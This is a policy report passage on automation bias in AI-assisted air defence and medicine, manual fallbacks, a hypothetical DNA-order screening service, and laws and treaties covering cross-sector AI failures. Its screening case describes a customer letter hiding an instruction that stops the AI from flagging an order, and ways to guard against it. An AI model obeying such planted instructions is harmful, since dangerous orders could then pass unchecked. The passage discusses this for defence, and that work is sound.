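The United States Navy and Army have both had disasters with automated air defences, for opposite reasons. In 1988, the warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, concluded otherwise. In 2003, the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame the accidents partly on a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

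Horowitz and Kahn then tested how people use such advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether partly hidden aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. After answering, most participants received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

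People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern is plausible but fairly weak evidence of bias, since changing an answer can also mean following correct advice. It does suggest that a single introductory course could make staff rely on AI more.

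In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all rounds and the public in 9.0%, but these figures understate the problem because they include rounds in which the advice was right.

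Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but that figure is harder to interpret because it may count some people as rejecting advice that matched the answer they had already given. The analysis includes about as many rounds as it would if it covered every easier round with AI advice.

The difference between the groups is encouraging because cadets learn about AI and decisions under pressure in their course. But the cadets also did better in practice rounds, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they do not claim to have shown that training caused it. Horowitz also told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

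There is less evidence on nuclear warning. An undergraduate thesis summarised in *AI-nuclear integration* used an online survey to place people in a hypothetical crisis like the one Stanislav Petrov faced, with an AI system giving advice. It reported signs of automation bias in both people and language models. The participants knew that nothing would happen if they were wrong, so the results are only a rough guide to what an officer would do.

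The aircraft experiments left out two conditions that matter in real work. Participants never had to notice something the system had failed to flag, which is the usual way a filter fails. They also didn't spend months using a tool that was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, which suggests that people will be least attentive when reviewing the most reliable tools.

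A heavy workload makes human approval a weaker safeguard. An analyst who reviews 400 actions in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, without breaks. If the tool is wrong once in 1,000 actions, the analyst will see an error about once every two and a half shifts, and approving will be correct the rest of the time. After a year, the analyst probably won't still be reading carefully.

Approval has become a formality if reviewers approve wrong recommendations along with right ones. Managers can test for this by planting wrong recommendations and checking whether reviewers reject them. Airport security services already project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and count what they miss. The same method would work for DNA orders or security alarms if the system stops planted items before they do harm.

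Reviewers also need a way to check the AI's output, because an officer who sees only its summary cannot judge whether it is true. It helps if reviewers see the original material and record their own view before they see the AI's. This takes longer, so an organisation may have to reserve it for the decisions that would be hardest to reverse. Reviewers must also be free to refuse approval, and they will soon learn to approve if a manager complains about every delay but never about a bad approval.

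### Manual fallback and recovery

When NotPetya struck the shipping company Maersk in 2017, it wiped the servers that controlled who could log in to the company's network. Maersk had about 150 of them, and each kept a copy of the others' data. As Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* the following year, the company had not planned for losing all of them at once. It found one intact copy, in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the server before the attack.

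The 150 servers were good protection against a fire in one building, but little better than a single server against malicious software that could reach them all. A backup copy that is disconnected from the network avoids this problem, but it goes out of date and someone has to make a new one. Even a good copy is no use if nobody knows how to restore it, so organisations need to practise restoring it on spare machines.

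People can also serve as a backup, but their skills can fade. In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but they had lost some of the thinking skills that go with it, and had trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without the usual map display.

Some early evidence suggests that medical AI has the same effect. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics whose doctors had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in workload or patients could explain some of the drop. Even so, the result is worrying for emergency plans that rely on experienced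 staff taking over from AI.

The remedy is to work without the AI regularly, for example one shift a month. The work will be slower, and staff will make some mistakes that the AI would have caught. Rehearsals can also be dangerous. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster began during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until emergency generators started, and operators had switched off several safety systems for the test. A hospital should rehearse a computer failure on one ward at a time and keep the computers ready to use.

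### One DNA screening service

Suppose a company screens 1,000 DNA orders a day for several suppliers. One AI tool predicts what each sequence does, and another reads the customer's documents. Both run on the same foundation model. Ordinary software compares each sequence with a list of known dangerous sequences, and three employees review every order that at least one of these checks flags.

| Failure | What would probably stop it | What would not help |
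|---|---|---|
| The AI does not recognise a redesigned toxin | A check on the customer that does not use the same model | Staged release, if every version has the weakness |
| An update makes the AI pass orders it used to flag | Test orders before the update goes live | A halt that responds only to crashes |
| A customer's letter contains a hidden instruction to approve the order | A rule that the AI cannot release an order on its own | A second tool built on the same model |
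| An intruder takes over an employee's email | Separate networks and passwords for email and orders | More screening of sequences |
| The AI service goes offline | An automatic hold, then manual review | Human approval of the AI's output |
| An update flags nearly every order | An automatic return to the previous version | More careful review by the same three people |

The rule about the customer's letter is easy to get wrong. If orders go ahead unless the company's AI flags them as suspicious, an instruction that stops the AI from flagging an order has the same effect as an approval, even if the AI itself never approves anything. The company would need to release an order only after another check has explicitly cleared it.

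If we apply the NRC's method and assume that both AI tools are wrong at the same time, we find a larger gap. The list comparison still works, but a redesigned toxin may not resemble anything on the list. Staff still review orders, but only flagged ones. An order for a redesigned toxin from a customer with forged documents could therefore pass every check without a person looking at it.

Calling each new customer's institution, at a number the company has found itself, would close some of that gap and delay only new customers. Staff could also review a random 2% of unflagged orders. This would catch any given dangerous order only one time in 50, but if the tools had begun to pass many doubtful orders, staff would probably notice within days.

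Xing and Lin suggest saving money by using fewer checks when the risk is low. This is sensible for accidental faults but riskier against a deliberate attacker, who will try to place the kind of order that the company considers low-risk.

In an outage, the company would struggle more with the backlog than with the technology. Suppose 1,000 orders arrive each day and staff can review only 60. After a week without the AI, nearly 6,600 orders would be waiting, and customers would be demanding their DNA. The company should decide beforehand which orders can ship without the AI, such as exact repeats of sequences it has already cleared for the same laboratory, and who has the authority to keep the rest on hold.

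## Which laws and agreements address failures that cross sectors?

No law or treaty appears to have been written for an AI failure that spreads between cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear systems, though several instruments cover parts of the problem. A law can reveal shared dependencies, and so which organisations would fail together. It can also limit those dependencies, for instance by requiring a fallback, or prepare organisations to respond together. Many existing instruments do little of this, and some are not legally binding.

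### Advice for industrial systems

Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and door locks. Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published advice in December 2025 on adding AI to these computers. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends that operators list their AI components and everything that relies on them, and that they require suppliers to disclose what AI is in their products and where the models run.

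An operator that did this would learn about its own dependencies. But the list stays with the operator, so nobody would find out that a water company and a vaccine factory relied on the same model.

The guidance does more to limit the damage. It warns that AI can raise the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly. It recommends sending data out of the control network instead of giving the AI access to it, keeping manual control or ordinary automation ready, and letting operators switch off AI features. Its firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

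The definition of operational technology includes building management and physical access controls, so the advice applies to a laboratory's ventilation and locks as well as a reactor's pumps. The advice is all voluntary, and it doesn't cover checks on DNA orders or intelligence reports.

### Europe's supervision of banks' suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) comes closest to revealing shared dependencies, though only in finance. Since January 2025, it has required financial firms to keep registers of their contracts for technology services. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the supervisors combined these registers to find the suppliers the whole sector depends on. They looked at how important each supplier was, whether it supported critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it.

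In November 2025, EU regulators designated 19 technology suppliers as critical under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them, along with data centre operators and telecommunications companies. Regulators can now examine these suppliers directly, including how they handle security, incident reporting and subcontracting, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third Party Providers* (2025). The regulators have only about 30 people for this work, fewer than two per supplier, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

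The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) binds financial firms more firmly than it binds their technology suppliers. If a supplier refuses to hand over information or admit inspectors, supervisors can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. But after an inspection they can only make recommendations, which the supplier may reject if it explains why. National authorities can then order financial firms to suspend or end their contracts with the supplier. This threat is least credible against the suppliers that firms depend on most, because the firms would have no alternative.

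The list of 19 includes no company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that buys a fraud detector contracts with its seller, so the developer of the model inside appears in the register only if somebody records it as a subcontractor. Other sectors could copy the register, but they would need a supervisor with the power to demand the data, as banks already had. DNA suppliers and militaries have no supervisor in common.

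### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for large models and for particular uses of AI. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act defines a systemic risk partly by whether the harm can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from a model to the products built on it. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

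This is the closest thing to a binding law on common-cause failure through a foundation model, but in practice developers concentrate on other dangers. Most leading Western developers have signed the code of practice, which requires them to always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include ordinary faults that make many customers' tools fail together, although a developer might have to consider such a fault as a threat to critical infrastructure.

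The rules on uses of AI classify some systems as "high-risk", including safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems will need to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. If a system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider will have to report it within two days of learning of it.

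These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had moved the high-risk deadlines to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

Much of what this report covers would still fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and its high-risk list does not include DNA screening. Its introductory text also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the infrastructure category, so a security tool that can disconnect thousands of computers may not count as high-risk. AI used as a safety component in a nuclear power plant probably does count, because the plant is part of the electricity supply.

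### Rules for DNA suppliers

In the United States, a 2024 White House framework required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. An executive order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Without further action by Congress, even a new version would cover only buyers with federal funding. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would legally require suppliers to screen orders.

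The EU has no general requirement for suppliers to screen orders or customers. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require both, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree to it. Britain has had voluntary screening guidance since October 2024. The Straits Times reported in 2026 that the British government was planning safeguards against the use of AI for biological weapons.

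None of these measures is designed to find out how many suppliers depend on the same screening tool. The most useful proposal for preventing repeated attempts, from the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, is a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The statement covers only that decision, not anything that leads up to it. If a president ordered a launch because an AI system mistook a reflection for a missile, a human would still have made the decision. The statement is also not a treaty and provides no way to check compliance.

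In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had already made a broader pledge to keep human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. "Informing" seems to include missile warning and intelligence. The United States put similar wording into the first version of its declaration on military AI in February 2023, but left it out of the version that other countries joined that November.

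American law also goes somewhat further than the Lima statement. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the requirement that people act to carry out the president's decision. However, this is a statement of policy and carries no penalty.

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The channel could be valuable if one country's AI agents strayed into the other's military networks, because officials could explain what happened before the other side finished investigating.

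A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers an older and stronger model. It required each country to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China appear to have no equivalent treaty. A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

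| Instrument | Reveals shared dependencies | Limits them | Prepares a joint response | Binds anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's guidance | Only to each operator | Recommends fallbacks | Recommends incident plans | No |
| DORA | Yes, in finance | Indirectly | Partly, in finance | Financial firms, and suppliers in part |
| EU AI Act | Slightly | Developers must reduce systemic risks | Requires some incident reports | Yes, but many duties start in 2027 or later |
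| DNA screening rules | No | No | Proposed in the US | Few suppliers |
| 2024 US-China statement | No | No | No | No |
| 2026 US-China incident channel | No | No | Yes | No penalty for failing to use it |

### The "Converging Risks" report

*Converging Risks* (2026) makes one of the most direct cases for governing these fields together. It comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded in 1945 by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs. More than 300 people attended the workshops behind the report. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, paid for the project.

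It argues that risk is shifting from "domain-specific" to "system-level." Governments used to handle nuclear weapons through arms control, disease through public health, and cyberattacks largely as a separate problem. AI is becoming part of all three, so failures are more likely to come from interactions between systems and harder to trace to one cause. For example, an intruder who disrupts the power supply could also degrade military surveillance that relies on AI.

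The Federation of American Scientists attributes the risk of cascading failures to three changes: people hand tasks to tightly connected systems and lose the time to intervene, opaque models make it harder to see what is happening, and competition gradually makes people less cautious.

The report organises its argument with a formula from national security, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Because the terms multiply, a technology that raised each by half would more than triple the risk. Nobody has measured the terms, so the formula is only a way to sort ideas. It also suits attacks better than accidents, because "threat" refers to actors with intentions and capabilities, and the CrowdStrike outage had no attacker. The report acknowledges elsewhere that harm can arise without one.

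It recommends a foundation of government capacity and five "pillars":

| Part | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Foundation: government capacity | Independent testing of models, more technical staff, a reserve of experts for emergencies, and shared warnings between governments |
| Pillar 1: measurement and early warning | Tests of reliability in real use, monitoring after release, and agreed thresholds for dangerous abilities |
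| Pillar 2: technical controls | Protection of models from theft, limits on dangerous capabilities, and published safety plans |
| Pillar 3: rules for deployment | Stricter review of high-risk uses, looser coupling, and a national hub for incident reports |
| Pillar 4: advantage for defenders | Early access to new models for trusted defenders, and AI for repairing software and screening DNA |
| Pillar 5: resilience | Backups, segmentation, outbreak response, crisis communication and exercises |

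The third and fifth pillars are the most relevant to cascades. The report's recommendations as a whole are more convincing than its diagnosis. Its claim that risk has shifted to the level of the whole system rests mainly on workshops and reasoning, not on a count of failures that crossed between fields. But working backups make a hospital safer even if that claim is wrong, which is why the report calls such measures "no-regrets investments".

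The report leaves some hard questions open for governments, such as which agency should have the new capacity and who counts as a trusted defender. It also has a gap on shared dependencies. Its suggested indicators of AI's progress include chip production, energy use and each industry's rate of AI adoption, but officials could not use these to identify which organisations rely on the same model.

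### Do regulators see only their own sector?

Some regulators already work across sectors. CISA works with 16, including civilian nuclear power, healthcare and finance. The EU's 2022 directive on critical entities requires governments to assess how essential sectors depend on one another, and a companion directive, NIS2, sets binding rules on cybersecurity and incident reporting across 18 sectors. The Future of Life Institute argues that policy experts have traditionally examined each technology in isolation, which is a fair description of much of the field but too strong a claim about regulators.

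Two larger gaps remain. Both directives leave national security and defence to individual governments, so the rules for civilian systems may not extend to military ones. Neither directive requires a public or private list of the models that organisations use, so regulators may know that two sectors are connected without knowing that they use the same AI.

The hospital, DNA screening service and intelligence agency described earlier all use tools that share one flawed model. If they were in the EU, the hospital might have to report a serious incident to a cybersecurity authority. The screening service might have no duty to report, depending on how its country classifies it. The intelligence agency would report to its own overseers in secret. The model's developer would be the most likely to notice the pattern, because at least two of the toolmakers might complain to it. If the three had downloaded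 the model and were running it themselves, the developer might not hear about the failures either.

This makes cooperation with developers important, but it still seems to be lacking. *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 2026 discussion in Washington at which experts urged developers and infrastructure companies to work together more closely. The panel included people from OpenAI and the telecommunications company Comcast.

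### A register of AI dependencies

Governments could extend the idea behind DORA to AI in other sectors. Each organisation that provides an essential service would record which models its tools use, what those models do and what happens if they fail. If 300 of 1,000 organisations relied on one model, and 200 of those had no fallback, officials could start with those 200.

Such a register would be expensive to keep accurate because models change so often. Collecting the data from toolmakers, who know which model they have built on, would be cheaper than collecting it from thousands of customers who may not know. Toolmakers could report changes as they make them. If they consider their choice of model a trade secret, they could disclose it to a regulator without making it public.

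The more serious objection is that attackers could use a register to choose targets. CISA and its partners include asset inventories among the engineering records that are "highly valuable to cyber adversaries". In January 2024, intruders broke into a system CISA used to collect security assessments from chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data, but it had to warn the companies that their data might have been stolen.

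A government can reduce this danger by leaving network diagrams and passwords out of the registers, keeping a separate register for each sector, and combining only the totals. The AI Act takes a similar precaution by having providers register high-risk AI for critical infrastructure with national authorities instead of in the EU's public database.

Attackers can already guess that many organisations depend on the largest AI companies. Attackers and defenders would gain most from learning about unexpected dependencies, such as a small toolmaker that serves both hospitals and DNA suppliers. The register is therefore worth having only if officials use it to get fallbacks installed, because collecting the data creates a risk of theft.

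Militaries will not add their systems to a civilian register, but they could receive a copy and privately compare it with their own list. A military that found it used the same model as most of the country's hospitals could then arrange a different fallback without disclosing anything. The hospitals would not know about the overlap, but that drawback is probably acceptable.

### Reporting incidents

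The Federation of American Scientists wants a national hub to collect reports of AI failures, near misses and discoveries of dangerous capabilities. Public records mostly cover failures that spread, so reports of near misses would help researchers estimate how often one failure leads to another.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report certain serious incidents. The Federation of American Scientists treats these laws as a way to gather evidence, not as a final national model. Because the laws apply to developers, a DNA supplier whose screening tool began to pass dangerous orders would not have to report it under either law.

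A useful reporting form would include the model's name and version, so that two organisations in different sectors could discover they had the same problem. A shared hub might also have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face recognise sooner that their alarms in July 2026 were related, if both had reported promptly.

Companies will hesitate to report mistakes that could bring fines or lawsuits. American aviation has dealt with this since 1976 by having pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. The same arrangement could work for AI, though reporting a mistake should not protect a reckless company from punishment.

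Filing many separate reports also takes time when staff have little to spare. A European company may have to report one incident to several authorities under different laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single place to submit reports required by several of these laws. This would save work and make patterns easier to notice, but it would also give intruders another valuable target.

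### Exercises

Exercises reveal fewer secrets than registers or incident reports because participants can work with an invented failure. The Federation of American Scientists recommends rehearsing responses to AI-enabled computer worms, AI-assisted weapons programmes, military escalation and a loss of control over AI. The aim is to find out who has the legal authority to act, whom they should call and what technical help is missing.

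CISA ran two exercises on AI security incidents with companies and other agencies in 2024, and used them to write a guide to sharing information voluntarily. An exercise on failures that cross sectors would need a wider group, including a DNA supplier, a hospital and a military officer. The organisers might give each participant one piece of the problem and measure how long the group took to realise that the pieces had a single cause.

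Exercises can cover only scenarios that someone has imagined, and their lessons are useless if nobody acts on them. From January to August 2019, the US health department led Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a respiratory virus spreading from China. It exposed shortages of medical supplies and confusion over who was in charge. Officials faced many of the same problems when Covid arrived a few months later.
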